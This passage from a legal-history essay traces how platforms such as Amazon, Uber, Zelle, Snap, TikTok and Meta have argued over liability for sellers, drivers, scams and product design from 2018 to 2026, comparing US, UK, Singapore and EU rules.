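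Her test would not have helped the insurer in *Erie*, because the Fourth Circuit refused Amazon immunity and Amazon won for another reason. Bolger did not need it. It could have helped Oberdorf, since the 2019 ruling held that Section 230 barred her claim that Amazon should have corrected the listing to warn of the danger. It might also have helped a California landlord who sued Airbnb in 2017 over tenants subletting through the site. The court held that Airbnb was immune because its hosts had written the listings.

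Two parts of the test are easy to meet, because any platform that takes a commission has a financial interest in the sale and nearly always shares the seller's purpose of making it. The result therefore depends on control, where the doctrine McPeak borrows fits badly. Joint enterprise traditionally requires each member to have an equal right to direct the business, and McPeak cites a 2020 patent case in Delaware that failed on this point. Amazon's sellers have nothing like an equal say, since their agreement gives Amazon "sole discretion" over how their listings look. If courts applied the requirement strictly, a platform could keep its immunity by taking complete control of its sellers.

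McPeak sometimes describes the element as a "shared" right of control, which avoids this problem but leaves courts to decide how much control is enough. Requiring control could also discourage useful supervision, as the Prodigy ruling had threatened to do. A marketplace that tested batteries before letting anyone sell them would create evidence that it controlled the sales. Strict liability for defective products discourages testing less, because a marketplace that is liable either way saves money by testing.

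## 2018–2026: Ride-hailing companies argue over drivers' costs and passengers' injuries

By 2018 Uber was operating in California under the state's permit for ride-hailing companies, and the EU's highest court had ruled that Uber provided a transport service. Uber still called itself a technology company, but now mainly to avoid particular costs, the largest of which was the cost of treating drivers as employees.

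In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about delivery drivers, the California Supreme Court adopted the "ABC test" for claims under the state's wage rules. A worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these things:

- **A:** the company does not control how the worker does the job
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business
- **C:** the worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work

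The court gave two examples for part B. A shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak passes, but a clothing company that hires seamstresses to sew dresses at home fails. A company can pass part A by supervising workers less, but not part B. In 2019 the legislature wrote the test into a statute, Assembly Bill 5, and applied it to more employment laws.

Part B gave Uber a new reason to call itself a technology company, because driving would then fall outside its business. Tony West, Uber's chief legal officer, described the business as "serving as a technology platform for several different types of digital marketplaces", according to TIME's *Why Uber Is Arguing Drivers Aren't Part of 'Core Business'* (2019). Uber pointed to its food and freight services as evidence, but those need drivers too. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge found that drivers were central to the business and ordered Uber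 and Lyft to stop classifying them as contractors. An appeals court upheld the order in October.

### What Proposition 22 gave drivers

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates had already put their own proposed exemption, Proposition 22, on the November 2020 ballot, and some threatened to leave California if it failed, according to SCOCAblog's *Constitutional or not, Proposition 22 is bad for California*. The campaign for it spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as the opponents, and won roughly 59% of the vote.

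Under Proposition 22, app-based drivers are contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them from working for competitors. In return, the company must provide certain benefits.

| | Employee in California | Driver under Proposition 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Minimum wage for all hours worked, plus overtime | 120% of the minimum wage, but only from accepting a job to finishing it |
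| Car expenses | Employer reimburses necessary costs | 30 cents a mile during jobs, adjusted for inflation after 2021 |
| Health insurance | Large employers must offer it to full-time staff or risk a federal penalty | A payment based on 82% of an average premium for drivers with at least 25 hours a week on jobs, and half as much for 15 to 25 hours |
| Injury at work | Workers' compensation | Accident insurance of at least $1 million for medical costs and lost income |

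To see how much the definition of working time matters, suppose a driver in 2021 is logged in for 40 hours a week. He spends 25 of them on jobs and drives 500 miles with passengers and 250 between rides. The minimum wage was $14 an hour, so Proposition 22 guarantees him 25 × $16.80, or $420, plus $150 for mileage, a total of $570. An employee paid for all 40 hours would get $560. Reimbursement at the federal tax rate of 56 cents a mile would add $420, bringing the total to $980.

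Despite the higher hourly rate, this driver's guarantee is therefore $410 lower. The health payment would narrow the gap, and a driver whose fares exceed the guarantee keeps the excess. A court might also have refused to count all of his waiting time as work. But waiting is a large part of the job, and under Proposition 22 the driver bears most of its cost.

A trial judge ruled against Proposition 22 in August 2021, as CalMatters' *California's gig worker fight is back in the courts* (2021) reported. An appeals court restored all but one section in 2023, and on July 25, 2024, the state Supreme Court upheld the law in *Castellanos v. State of California*. The court addressed only the challengers' argument that voters could not exclude drivers from workers' compensation because the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over it. It held that voters could legislate on the subject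 too. Uber's *Proposition 22 Upheld* (2024) called the ruling "A Victory for Drivers and Democracy".

The court did not have to decide whether driving was outside Uber's usual business, because Proposition 22 had replaced that test for app-based drivers. Uber had lost that argument in court before voters passed the measure, which it had helped fund.

### Britain and the European Union

British law has a category between employee and self-employed called "worker". Workers get the minimum wage and paid holidays but not every protection an employee has. In *Uber v Aslam*, London drivers claimed this status. Uber answered that it was only the drivers' legal agent, taking bookings on behalf of thousands of small transport businesses. An employment tribunal called that idea "faintly ridiculous" in 2016.

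The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the drivers in February 2021. It relied on how the work was done more than on the wording of Uber's contracts. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalized drivers who turned down too many trips, managed them through passenger ratings and kept their contact with passengers to a minimum. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in to the app within their licensed area and willing to accept trips. Uber announced the next month that it would pay the minimum wage, but only from the moment a driver accepted a trip. Uber had conceded that the law applied, and the remaining dispute was over whether it had to pay drivers for the time they spent waiting for trips.

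The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each country's law and practice determine what counts as control, so similar drivers may be classified differently in different countries.

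The directive applies to companies that organize people's work through an electronic service and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about those people. Uber's description of itself as a technology company, which it relied on in the Barcelona taxi case, therefore helps to bring it within the law.

### Passengers' claims over assaults

Passengers who say that drivers assaulted them have also sued Uber. By July 2026 the company faced nearly 4,000 of these lawsuits in federal court, all assigned to Judge Charles Breyer, according to *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* (2026), a summary by the litigation support company Verus. More than 500 others were in California's state courts. Uber's main defense is again that its drivers are independent contractors. The courts have tried a few test cases to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

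In a 2025 trial in San Francisco, a woman said that her Uber driver had assaulted her in 2016, and argued that the company had resisted precautions such as dashboard cameras and fingerprint checks. The jury found Uber negligent but awarded her no damages, because it did not find that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. A negligence claim requires proof that a particular precaution would have made a difference, which is difficult when the harm comes from a deliberate crime.

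The $8.5 million verdict based on apparent agency came in Phoenix in February 2026. Jaylynn Dean was drunk when her Uber driver ended the trip early and raped her in the back of his car in November 2023. Uber's software detected the stop and sent her a message asking if she was OK, but she did not see it. Uber maintained that she had consented, though the driver admitted in his deposition that she was probably too drunk to do so.

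The jury rejected her negligence claim because the driver had shown no obvious red flags when Uber accepted him, a juror told Courthouse News (*Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*). The jury awarded about a third of the $24 million she had requested in compensation and none of the more than $120 million she had requested in punitive damages.

Apparent agency allowed the jury to hold Uber liable anyway, because the doctrine depends less on Uber's contract with the driver than on what Uber led the passenger to reasonably believe. One juror thought it was natural for Dean to believe the driver worked for Uber, because Uber's own social media posts refer to riding with "your Uber driver". Uber could weaken apparent agency claims by prominently telling every passenger that the driver does not work for it, but its brand depends on passengers trusting a stranger's car because Uber sent it.

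In March 2026 Uber asked Breyer to throw out the verdict, arguing that Arizona law does not hold a company liable for someone who only appears to be its employee (Kang, 2026, *Uber Says $8.5M Bellwether Sex Assault Verdict Can't Stand*). Uber had also said it would appeal over the jury instructions.

In a case tried in Charlotte in April 2026, a passenger said that in 2019 her driver grabbed her inner thigh as she was getting out and asked if he could "keep her". The driver denied touching her. Uber had chosen this case for trial, and the passenger had dropped her negligence claim.

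Before the trial, Breyer ruled that Uber was a "common carrier" under North Carolina law. A common carrier is a business that transports the public for payment, and it cannot delegate its duty to carry passengers safely to a contractor. Uber had argued that it connects passengers with drivers and does not carry anyone itself (Varona, 2026, *Uber Had 'Non-Delegable Duty,' Judge Finds In Assault MDL*). Breyer pointed to Uber's advertising and its control over rides.

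The ruling left the jury to decide only whether the attack had happened. The jury found that the driver had committed battery and awarded $5,000. Uber called the sum "a tiny fraction of previous demands" (McAvoy, 2026, *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior*), but in May it gave notice that it would appeal. The ruling matters more to Uber than the sum does, because a passenger in North Carolina who proves an assault may not need to prove that Uber was careless. That effect is limited to North Carolina. Breyer noted that the state, unlike Florida and Texas, had not exempted ride-hailing companies from common carrier liability.

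**Texas passenger, October 2026.** The next test case would have put more weight on negligence. Breyer had said in July that the earlier verdicts gave no clear guidance on whether Uber was negligent. The plaintiff said a driver had forced her to perform oral sex during a 2020 ride, and a court had already sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Uber settled less than 48 hours after jury selection, according to *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (PR Newswire, 2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Uber had already settled more than 400 other cases.

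In July 2025 Breyer dismissed fraud claims based on Uber slogans such as "Don't drink and drive, call an Uber", which he considered too generic to mislead anyone. But the next year he treated Uber's advertising as evidence that the company was in the transport business.

### Whether Proposition 22 covers injuries

Uber has also tried to use Proposition 22 outside employment law. In 2023 it cited the measure in a state workplace-safety case, and it has argued that the measure protects it from liability for drivers' negligence. Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that voters decided how companies must treat drivers, not who pays when a driver hurts someone.

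In 2023 an Uber driver stopped beside an Orange County freeway at night after a passenger vomited. The passenger's friend, 23-year-old Emily Normandin-Parker, got out too, and traffic hit and killed her. The driver left, pulled over at the next exit and called Uber about a cleaning fee.

Her parents' claim went to a private arbitrator, as Uber's terms require. Uber argued that it was a technology platform connecting riders with independent drivers. The arbitrator, a retired judge, found Uber vicariously liable and awarded the parents $40 million, which Uber and the driver must pay jointly, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) reported that he also rejected the argument based on Proposition 22.

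Another arbitrator had ruled against Uber in March 2026. Homampour (2026), a plaintiffs' lawyer, argues in *Uber/Lyft are liable for the drivers they put on the road* that section 5354 of California's utilities code makes a permit holder responsible for its drivers' negligence, whether or not they are employees. If he is right, the permit that let Uber operate legally from 2013 also made it liable for its drivers' careless driving. But arbitration awards set no precedent, so Uber can make the same argument against the next family that brings a claim.

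### Uninsured drivers

California's 2014 insurance law required $1 million of cover for crashes caused by an uninsured or underinsured driver, such as one who runs a red light and hits an Uber carrying a passenger. In 2025, Senate Bill 371 cut this cover to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, starting January 1, 2026. The $1 million policy for crashes that the Uber driver causes did not change.

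If the stranger causes a passenger $500,000 in losses, the old cover would have paid all of it. The new cover pays $60,000, and she has to seek the other $440,000 from her own insurance or from a driver who probably has little money.

Uber and Lyft gained lower insurance costs. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1340, lets drivers unionize and bargain collectively while remaining contractors, but drivers also lost insurance cover for injuries they suffer when another motorist hits their car. Passengers may get lower fares if the companies pass on the savings, at the expense of the few who are seriously injured.

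This dispute was only about who should bear the loss. Nobody argued that Uber was exempt from insurance rules, and Uber could reasonably say that it can do little to prevent a stranger from driving badly. The case for the higher amount of cover was that a large company, unlike an injured passenger, can spread a rare, ruinous loss over millions of fares. Competition for customers is unlikely to restore that amount, because passengers willing to pay for more protection would have difficulty finding out how much cover a ride includes.

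### How much of the coverage denial is left

Uber no longer seriously claims that ride-hailing rules in general do not apply to it. It holds permits, buys the required insurance and negotiates over the amounts. In disputes over who pays, however, it still argues that particular legal definitions do not cover it. It says that driving is not its usual business, that it is not a common carrier and that its drivers are not its legal agents. Winning any of these arguments would leave a particular cost with the driver or the passenger.

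Uber's success has depended heavily on who decides. Voters and legislators have often given it what it wanted, including Proposition 22, the exemptions in Florida and Texas, and the 2025 insurance cut. Judges and arbitrators have been much less receptive, and juries have given mixed results. Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, a law review article that builds on Pollman and Barry's work, suggests this is because private plaintiffs, unlike elected officials, do not need votes.

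## 2018–2026: Banks, payment apps and platforms argue over who repays scam victims

Before instant transfers became common, Regulation E and card chargebacks determined who bore the losses from most payment fraud in the United States. Neither helped a PayPal buyer who paid from his bank account for a camera that never arrived, because he had authorized the payment.

In an authorized payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to send him money. The transfer passes the bank's security checks because the customer is using her own password, and an accomplice empties the receiving account before she realizes it was a scam. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

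Under the old rules, a bank usually owes a customer her money back if a criminal tricks her into revealing her password and then empties her account, but it may owe her nothing if he tricks her into making the transfer herself. The Council of the EU (2026), in the agreed text of a new Payment Services Regulation, accepts that these scams are "blurring the difference" between authorized and unauthorized payments. Banks defend the distinction by arguing that people who expect a refund will take less care.

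To compare four legal systems, suppose a saver loses £10,000, or the same amount in her own currency, in one of three ways:

- **Stolen password:** A text message that seems to come from her bank links to a fake login page. She enters her password, and the thief uses it to send the money to an accomplice.
- **Fake bank:** An advertisement on a social network leads to a copy of her bank's website, where a "fraud team" persuades her to move her money to a "safe account".
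- **Fake investment:** An advertisement on the same network persuades her to send the money to a trading company that does not exist.

The table assumes that the accomplice has disappeared and that the saver was not grossly negligent.

| | Stolen password | Fake bank | Fake investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Her bank, apart from a limited share | Usually the saver | The saver |
| United Kingdom | Her bank, apart from a small share | Her bank and the accomplice's bank, £4,950 each; the saver, £100 | The same as for a fake bank |
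| Singapore | Her bank or telecom company, if it failed in a listed duty; otherwise the saver | The saver | The saver |
| European Union (agreed, not yet law) | Her bank, apart from €50 at most | Her bank, which can sometimes recover the money from the social network | The saver, unless a bank failed in a duty such as monitoring payments |

### The United States and the Zelle suits

Much of the American argument concerns Zelle, an instant-transfer network that banks build into their own apps. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. Since 2023, Zelle's rules have required banks to repay some victims of impostor scams, so a customer tricked by someone posing as her bank may get her money back. But Early Warning Services decides which cases qualify.

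In December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning and three of its owners. It dropped the case in March 2025, after President Trump fired its director and his administration halted nearly all its work, as Fortune (2025) reported. The bureau cannot bring the same claims again. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning in August 2025, alleging that its refusal to adopt critical safety features let criminals steal more than $1 billion. She also accused the company of rushing Zelle out in 2017 to compete with Venmo and PayPal, according to JURIST's *New York AG brings corporate fraud charges against payment platform Zelle*.

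Early Warning asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it merely operates a payment network and is not responsible for what criminals do on it. This is nearly the original tool-provider defense, 42 years after *Sony*. The American Bankers Association filed a brief supporting dismissal (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*, 2026).

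On July 20, 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond let nearly all of the case go ahead. She rejected the network argument because the complaint alleged misconduct by Early Warning itself, in how it designed, operated, monitored and marketed Zelle, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog. Plaintiffs suing Lyft took a similar approach, attacking the design of its app instead of its drivers' conduct. The ruling made no new law on payment networks, according to the same blog, because the judge had to accept the allegations as true. Zelle plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026).

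Zelle publicly responded to the suit by arguing that scams "don't start on Zelle", because criminals manipulate people long before any money moves, and that James's approach would guarantee payouts to criminals. The company also puts fraud and scams at 0.02% of transactions, according to Payment Expert (2026). That figure is consistent with James's, since a tiny share of a very large total can still exceed $1 billion over several years. A low rate also doesn't show whether cheap safeguards would have reduced it further.

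James is relying on New York's fraud and consumer protection laws, so even a complete victory would not change Regulation E. It might bring refunds for past victims and better safeguards on Zelle, but future victims of investment scams would still have no general right to a refund from their banks.

### The United Kingdom: two firms split the loss

In Britain, payment firms have had to repay most victims of these scams since October 7, 2024. Some banks had already been doing so under a voluntary code. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. A parallel rule covers CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. For the saver in the fake bank scam, the process works like this:

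1. **Claim.** She reports the scam to her bank within 13 months.
2. **Check.** The bank can refuse if she fell well short of the expected level of care, for example by ignoring a specific warning. It can also refuse if the case is really a dispute with a genuine seller.
3. **Refund.** The bank repays her £10,000, minus an optional deduction of up to £100.
4. **Split.** The firm that held the accomplice's account pays her bank half of the £9,900, which leaves each of them £4,950 out of pocket.

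Firms do not have to repay more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the rule began, after payment firms warned about the effect on smaller companies. Frontier found that the lower limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims and more than 95% of their value.

Charging the receiving firm was the bigger change. That firm opened the accomplice's account, and it can notice when a new customer receives large sums from strangers and withdraws them at once. It can often prevent the loss at the lowest cost, but it previously had little reason to act because the loss fell on the victim or her bank. An equal split ignores which firm was more careless in a particular case, but it is simple to apply because the two firms do not have to argue about fault.

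The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier to evaluate it. In the first year, the value of these scams was about 21% (£73 million) below its 2023 level. Firms repaid 65% of all scam losses, up from 54%. The regulator's own figure is higher, at 88% over the first 18 months, because it excludes payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, which Frontier includes.

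Total repayments did not increase, because the fall in fraud offset the higher repayment rate. But firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting. Frontier subtracted this from the £73 million to estimate a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

The rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. The best evidence that it had an effect is that fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most. But some criminals may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. The first-year figures also miss many long-running investment scams, whose victims may not yet know they have lost their money, so the £73 million could shrink as claims come in.

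The results only partly address Zelle's warning about guaranteed payouts. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. However, Frontier cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a protection they don't know about.

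### Singapore: bank, then telecom company, then customer

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It covers phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake message or website to obtain someone's login details and then makes a payment with them. It does not cover payments that victims send themselves, so it would not help someone who sends money to a scammer posing as a bank or selling a fake investment.

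For the stolen password scam, the framework asks who failed in a listed duty, in a fixed order:

1. **Bank.** Banks must, for example, wait 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token on an account before allowing high-risk actions, alert customers to outgoing payments and let them freeze their accounts at any hour. If the saver's bank let the thief use a new token immediately, it repays the full £10,000.
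2. **Telecom company.** If the bank met its duties, the next question is whether the telecom company did. It must block texts that use a sender's name but come through unauthorized channels, and it must filter out known malicious links. If it failed, it pays the full £10,000.
3. **Customer.** If both companies met their duties, the saver bears the loss, although she can still take her complaint to a dispute resolution body.

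Banks come first in the order of responsibility because they hold customers' money. Including telecom companies was unusual because elsewhere they could generally argue that they only carried messages. The order does not include social networks.

The framework resembles a negligence rule that lists the required precautions in advance. Companies know exactly what to do, but a bank that has taken every listed precaution has less reason to look for a better one. The British rule makes banks pay even when they did nothing wrong, so any new safeguard that prevents scams saves them money. American law is also more generous to the saver in the stolen password scam, since her bank owes her most of the money even if it broke no rule.

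### The European Union: when platforms must pay

Banks and payment apps have long complained that they pay for scams that begin on other companies' services. In October 2024 the payment company Revolut called on Meta, which owns Facebook, to help repay victims, arguing that platforms had no incentive to stop scams while they paid none of the cost. The argument has some force, since a social network can earn advertising revenue from scammers. But Revolut would also save money if platforms shared the cost, and a bank can see the payment, which a social network usually cannot.

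Consumer groups mainly wanted banks to pay more. BEUC's *More protection when making payments* says European consumers have borne most losses because they are often considered "grossly negligent" after falling for very sophisticated tricks.

The EU's negotiators decided that refunding every victim would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less vigilant, so they compromised. The agreed text gives a full refund only to consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. The victim has to report the scam to the bank and the police without undue delay. The bank then has 15 business days to repay her or justify a refusal, and it has to prove any claim that she was grossly negligent.

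The saver in the fake investment scam has no such right. She gets a refund only if a payment firm failed in a duty, such as monitoring transactions for signs of fraud or checking that the recipient's name matches the account. If the accomplice's bank failed to monitor, it must reimburse her bank. In the EU the receiving bank pays only when it is at fault, whereas in Britain it pays half of every refund.

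Platforms pay only in narrower circumstances, and they pay the bank, not the victim. The EU's safe harbor for hosts, now part of the Digital Services Act, still applies. Under the new regulation, the fake bank scam would work out as follows:

1. A saver loses £10,000, and her bank refunds her.
2. The bank has to tell the social network about the advertisement that deceived her.
3. If the network removes it promptly and had no earlier reason to know about it, the network owes nothing and the bank bears the loss.
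4. If the network leaves the advertisement up and a second saver loses £10,000, that saver's bank refunds her and can then recover the money from the network.

This is close to the rule for American hosts under copyright law. René Repasi, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, called the platform provision "a win for the Parliament" in Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Banks gained less than that suggests, because a platform owes them nothing until they have lost money. A platform that ignores warnings about a fake investment may owe nothing under this provision, because in most such cases no bank has refunded the victim.

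A separate advertising rule deals with that scam more directly. The largest platforms and search engines would have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorization, and refuse the advertisement if they receive none. They would also have to make best efforts to check the proof, if automated tools can do so proportionately.

None of this is law yet. Negotiators reached the deal in November 2025, and Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, Berryman reported a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament still had to hold a second vote. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after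 the regulation enters into force, according to the software company Finologee, so savers are unlikely to benefit before late 2028.

### Synapse and the missing ledger

All of these systems depend on someone being able to show where the money went. The collapse of Synapse in 2024 left some American savers without that proof, although nobody had scammed them.

Synapse sold software that connected finance apps to banks. An app such as Yotta, which offered savings accounts with prizes, had no banking license, so Synapse opened accounts for the app's customers through partner banks, which pooled many customers' money. Customers saw a balance in the app and often believed they had an insured bank account.

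Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Within weeks, partner banks had frozen payments and many thousands of people could not reach their savings. The court-appointed trustee, former FDIC chair Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. FDIC insurance did not cover the gap because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had.

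To see why the records could not settle the matter, suppose 1,000 customers each have $100 in an app. Synapse's ledger lists 1,000 names and a total of $100,000. Bank A has $50,000 in a pooled account and Bank B has $20,000, but neither has a reliable list of whose money it is. Bank A believes Synapse moved the other $30,000 to Bank B, but Bank B has no record of receiving it.

The app's records show only what it told its customers. Synapse's ledger shows how much each customer should have, but not which bank holds the money, and its balances do not match the cash at the banks. Each bank's books show how much it holds, but not for whom. A bank that paid every customer who asked might hand over money belonging to another bank's customers, so each bank has a reason to wait. In the real case, the banks disagreed about who held what, and Synapse was no longer operating, so it could not resolve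 the dispute.

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a record-keeping rule for banks that hold such pooled accounts. It would cover accounts where customers own a share of the money and can direct payments from it to other people. The bank would have to keep records of each customer's balance and reconcile them every business day. Another company could keep the records only if the bank had direct and continuous access to them, even if that company became insolvent. The proposal put the duty on banks, which the FDIC can supervise, rather than on companies like Synapse. Banks are also well placed to prevent the problem because they can refuse to work with a company that will not share its ledger.

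PayPal's *Comments on Proposed "Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts" Rule* (2025) asked for an exemption for licensed money transmitters. PayPal argued that state regulators already supervise its records and require it to hold safe assets worth at least as much as it owes its customers. It also argued that most of its pooled accounts fall outside the rule because individual customers have a claim against PayPal but don't own any part of the accounts.

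In 2002 PayPal took nearly the opposite position, insisting that it was only its customers' legal agent. Now that it has state licenses, it can say openly that it owes customers their balances and keeps the interest. It still acts as an agent for some customers, such as those with a PayPal debit card, and places their money in banks with insurance that passes through to them.

PayPal is right that if it failed, a trustee would not have to work out which customer owned which part of a bank account. But customers without that insurance would depend on the accuracy of PayPal's own ledger, and on state examiners noticing any errors.

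## 2018–2026: Hosts are sued over their own design

In the United States, Section 230 usually protects social networks from lawsuits over what their users post. More and more victims have therefore sued over the product itself, arguing that the company built a feature that would be dangerous whatever anyone had posted. This puts the host in the same position as Lyft when an injured pedestrian challenged the design of its app.

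### The Speed Filter

On the evening of May 28, 2017, three friends aged 17 to 20 were driving in Wisconsin when one of them used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which shows the user's speed over a photo or video. The car reached 123 miles an hour, left the road at about 113 and hit a tree, killing all three. The parents of two of them sued Snap, Snapchat's owner.

Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many suspected that taking a picture at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents alleged that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, at least three earlier crashes and another lawsuit. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving but had not restricted the app at dangerous speeds.

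A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw wrote that a company is immune only if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue comes from someone else. Snap met only the first condition. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met without changing anything its users posted. And Snap had made the filter and the reward system itself.

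Snap also argued that it had only supplied neutral tools. Wardlaw accepted that such tools do not make a company the author of what people create with them, but found that a company can still be liable for the tools themselves.

Under her ruling, the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys other people's pictures of speeding. EFF stresses this limit because plaintiffs in other cases have described harm from users' posts as bad design. The court also did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash. Snap announced in June 2021 that it would remove the filter.

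### Recommendations

A recommendation algorithm is much harder to separate from users' posts than a speed filter is, because it works by choosing among those posts. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015 argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protected those recommendations, because the claim seemed likely to fail anyway for reasons the Court gave the same day in *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

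That case concerned Nawras Alassaf, one of 39 people killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub on January 1, 2017. His relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies had known for years that the group recruited on their sites, and that their algorithms had steered its posts to people likely to be interested. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, assumed this was true and still ruled for the companies. He reasoned that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had at most "stood back and watched". He noted that phone companies are not normally accomplices to drug deals arranged by phone.

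A stronger link to the crime could have made the companies liable, but the family did not allege that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack or that the companies had given Islamic State special treatment. The companies might also have been liable if their help had been so pervasive that it contributed to every attack by the group. Thomas reasoned that more knowledge could make up for less assistance, and vice versa. He also left open the possibility of liability for sellers of ordinary goods who behave unusually, citing a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use.

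Because *Gonzalez* left Section 230 alone, lower courts had to decide how it applies to recommendations. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You Page", a feed the app selects for each user, showed her a video of the Blackout Challenge, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let her mother's suit go ahead. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's curation of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 covers only other people's speech. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

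Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with part of the ruling, would have let the family sue TikTok for continuing to distribute videos it knew were dangerous. Kenneth Zeran had lost with the same argument in 1997.

Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objected that the suit targeted the wrong party and noted that the challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. Even McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. That reasoning does seem too broad. A newspaper that picks which letters to print is expressing itself, but it is also publishing other people's letters, and Section 230 protects publishing. If selecting a post made it the host's own speech, a host could lose its immunity by moderating its site, much as moderation exposed Prodigy to liability.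 In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled the other way in *M.P. v. Meta*, holding that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithm in a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

| What the victim complains of | Example | Is the host immune? |
|---|---|---|
| It left a harmful post up | *Zeran* | Yes |
| Its own feature encouraged the danger | *Lemmon* | No |
| It recommended a harmful post that the user had not looked for | *Anderson* | No in the Third Circuit, yes in the Fourth |
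| Its features keep children on the app too long | The 2026 trials | Not according to the trial courts in California and New Mexico |

### Los Angeles

The companies behind the largest apps face thousands of suits from young people, school districts and governments over the last kind of claim. In the first to reach a verdict, a woman known as Kaley said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a small child and left her depressed and anxious. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) described her claim as one of failure to warn of the risks of using the platforms. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million.

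Meta answered that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google came closer to denying that such claims cover YouTube, which its spokesman called "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

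Meta can easily afford $4.2 million, but a thousand verdicts like Kaley's would cost the companies $6 billion. They have since settled most of the cases chosen for trial. The second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers who said they had started on YouTube as early as age three, ended on November 2 when Snap, the last defendant, settled (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). The first school district picked for trial had already settled with every company. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The deal cut short a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement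 with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The size of these settlements suggests that Meta took the risk seriously, but they leave the Section 230 question undecided.

### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and took the case to judgment. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the complaint targeted the design of Meta's products and what the company had told the public about their safety, and deliberately avoided treating Meta as a publisher. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

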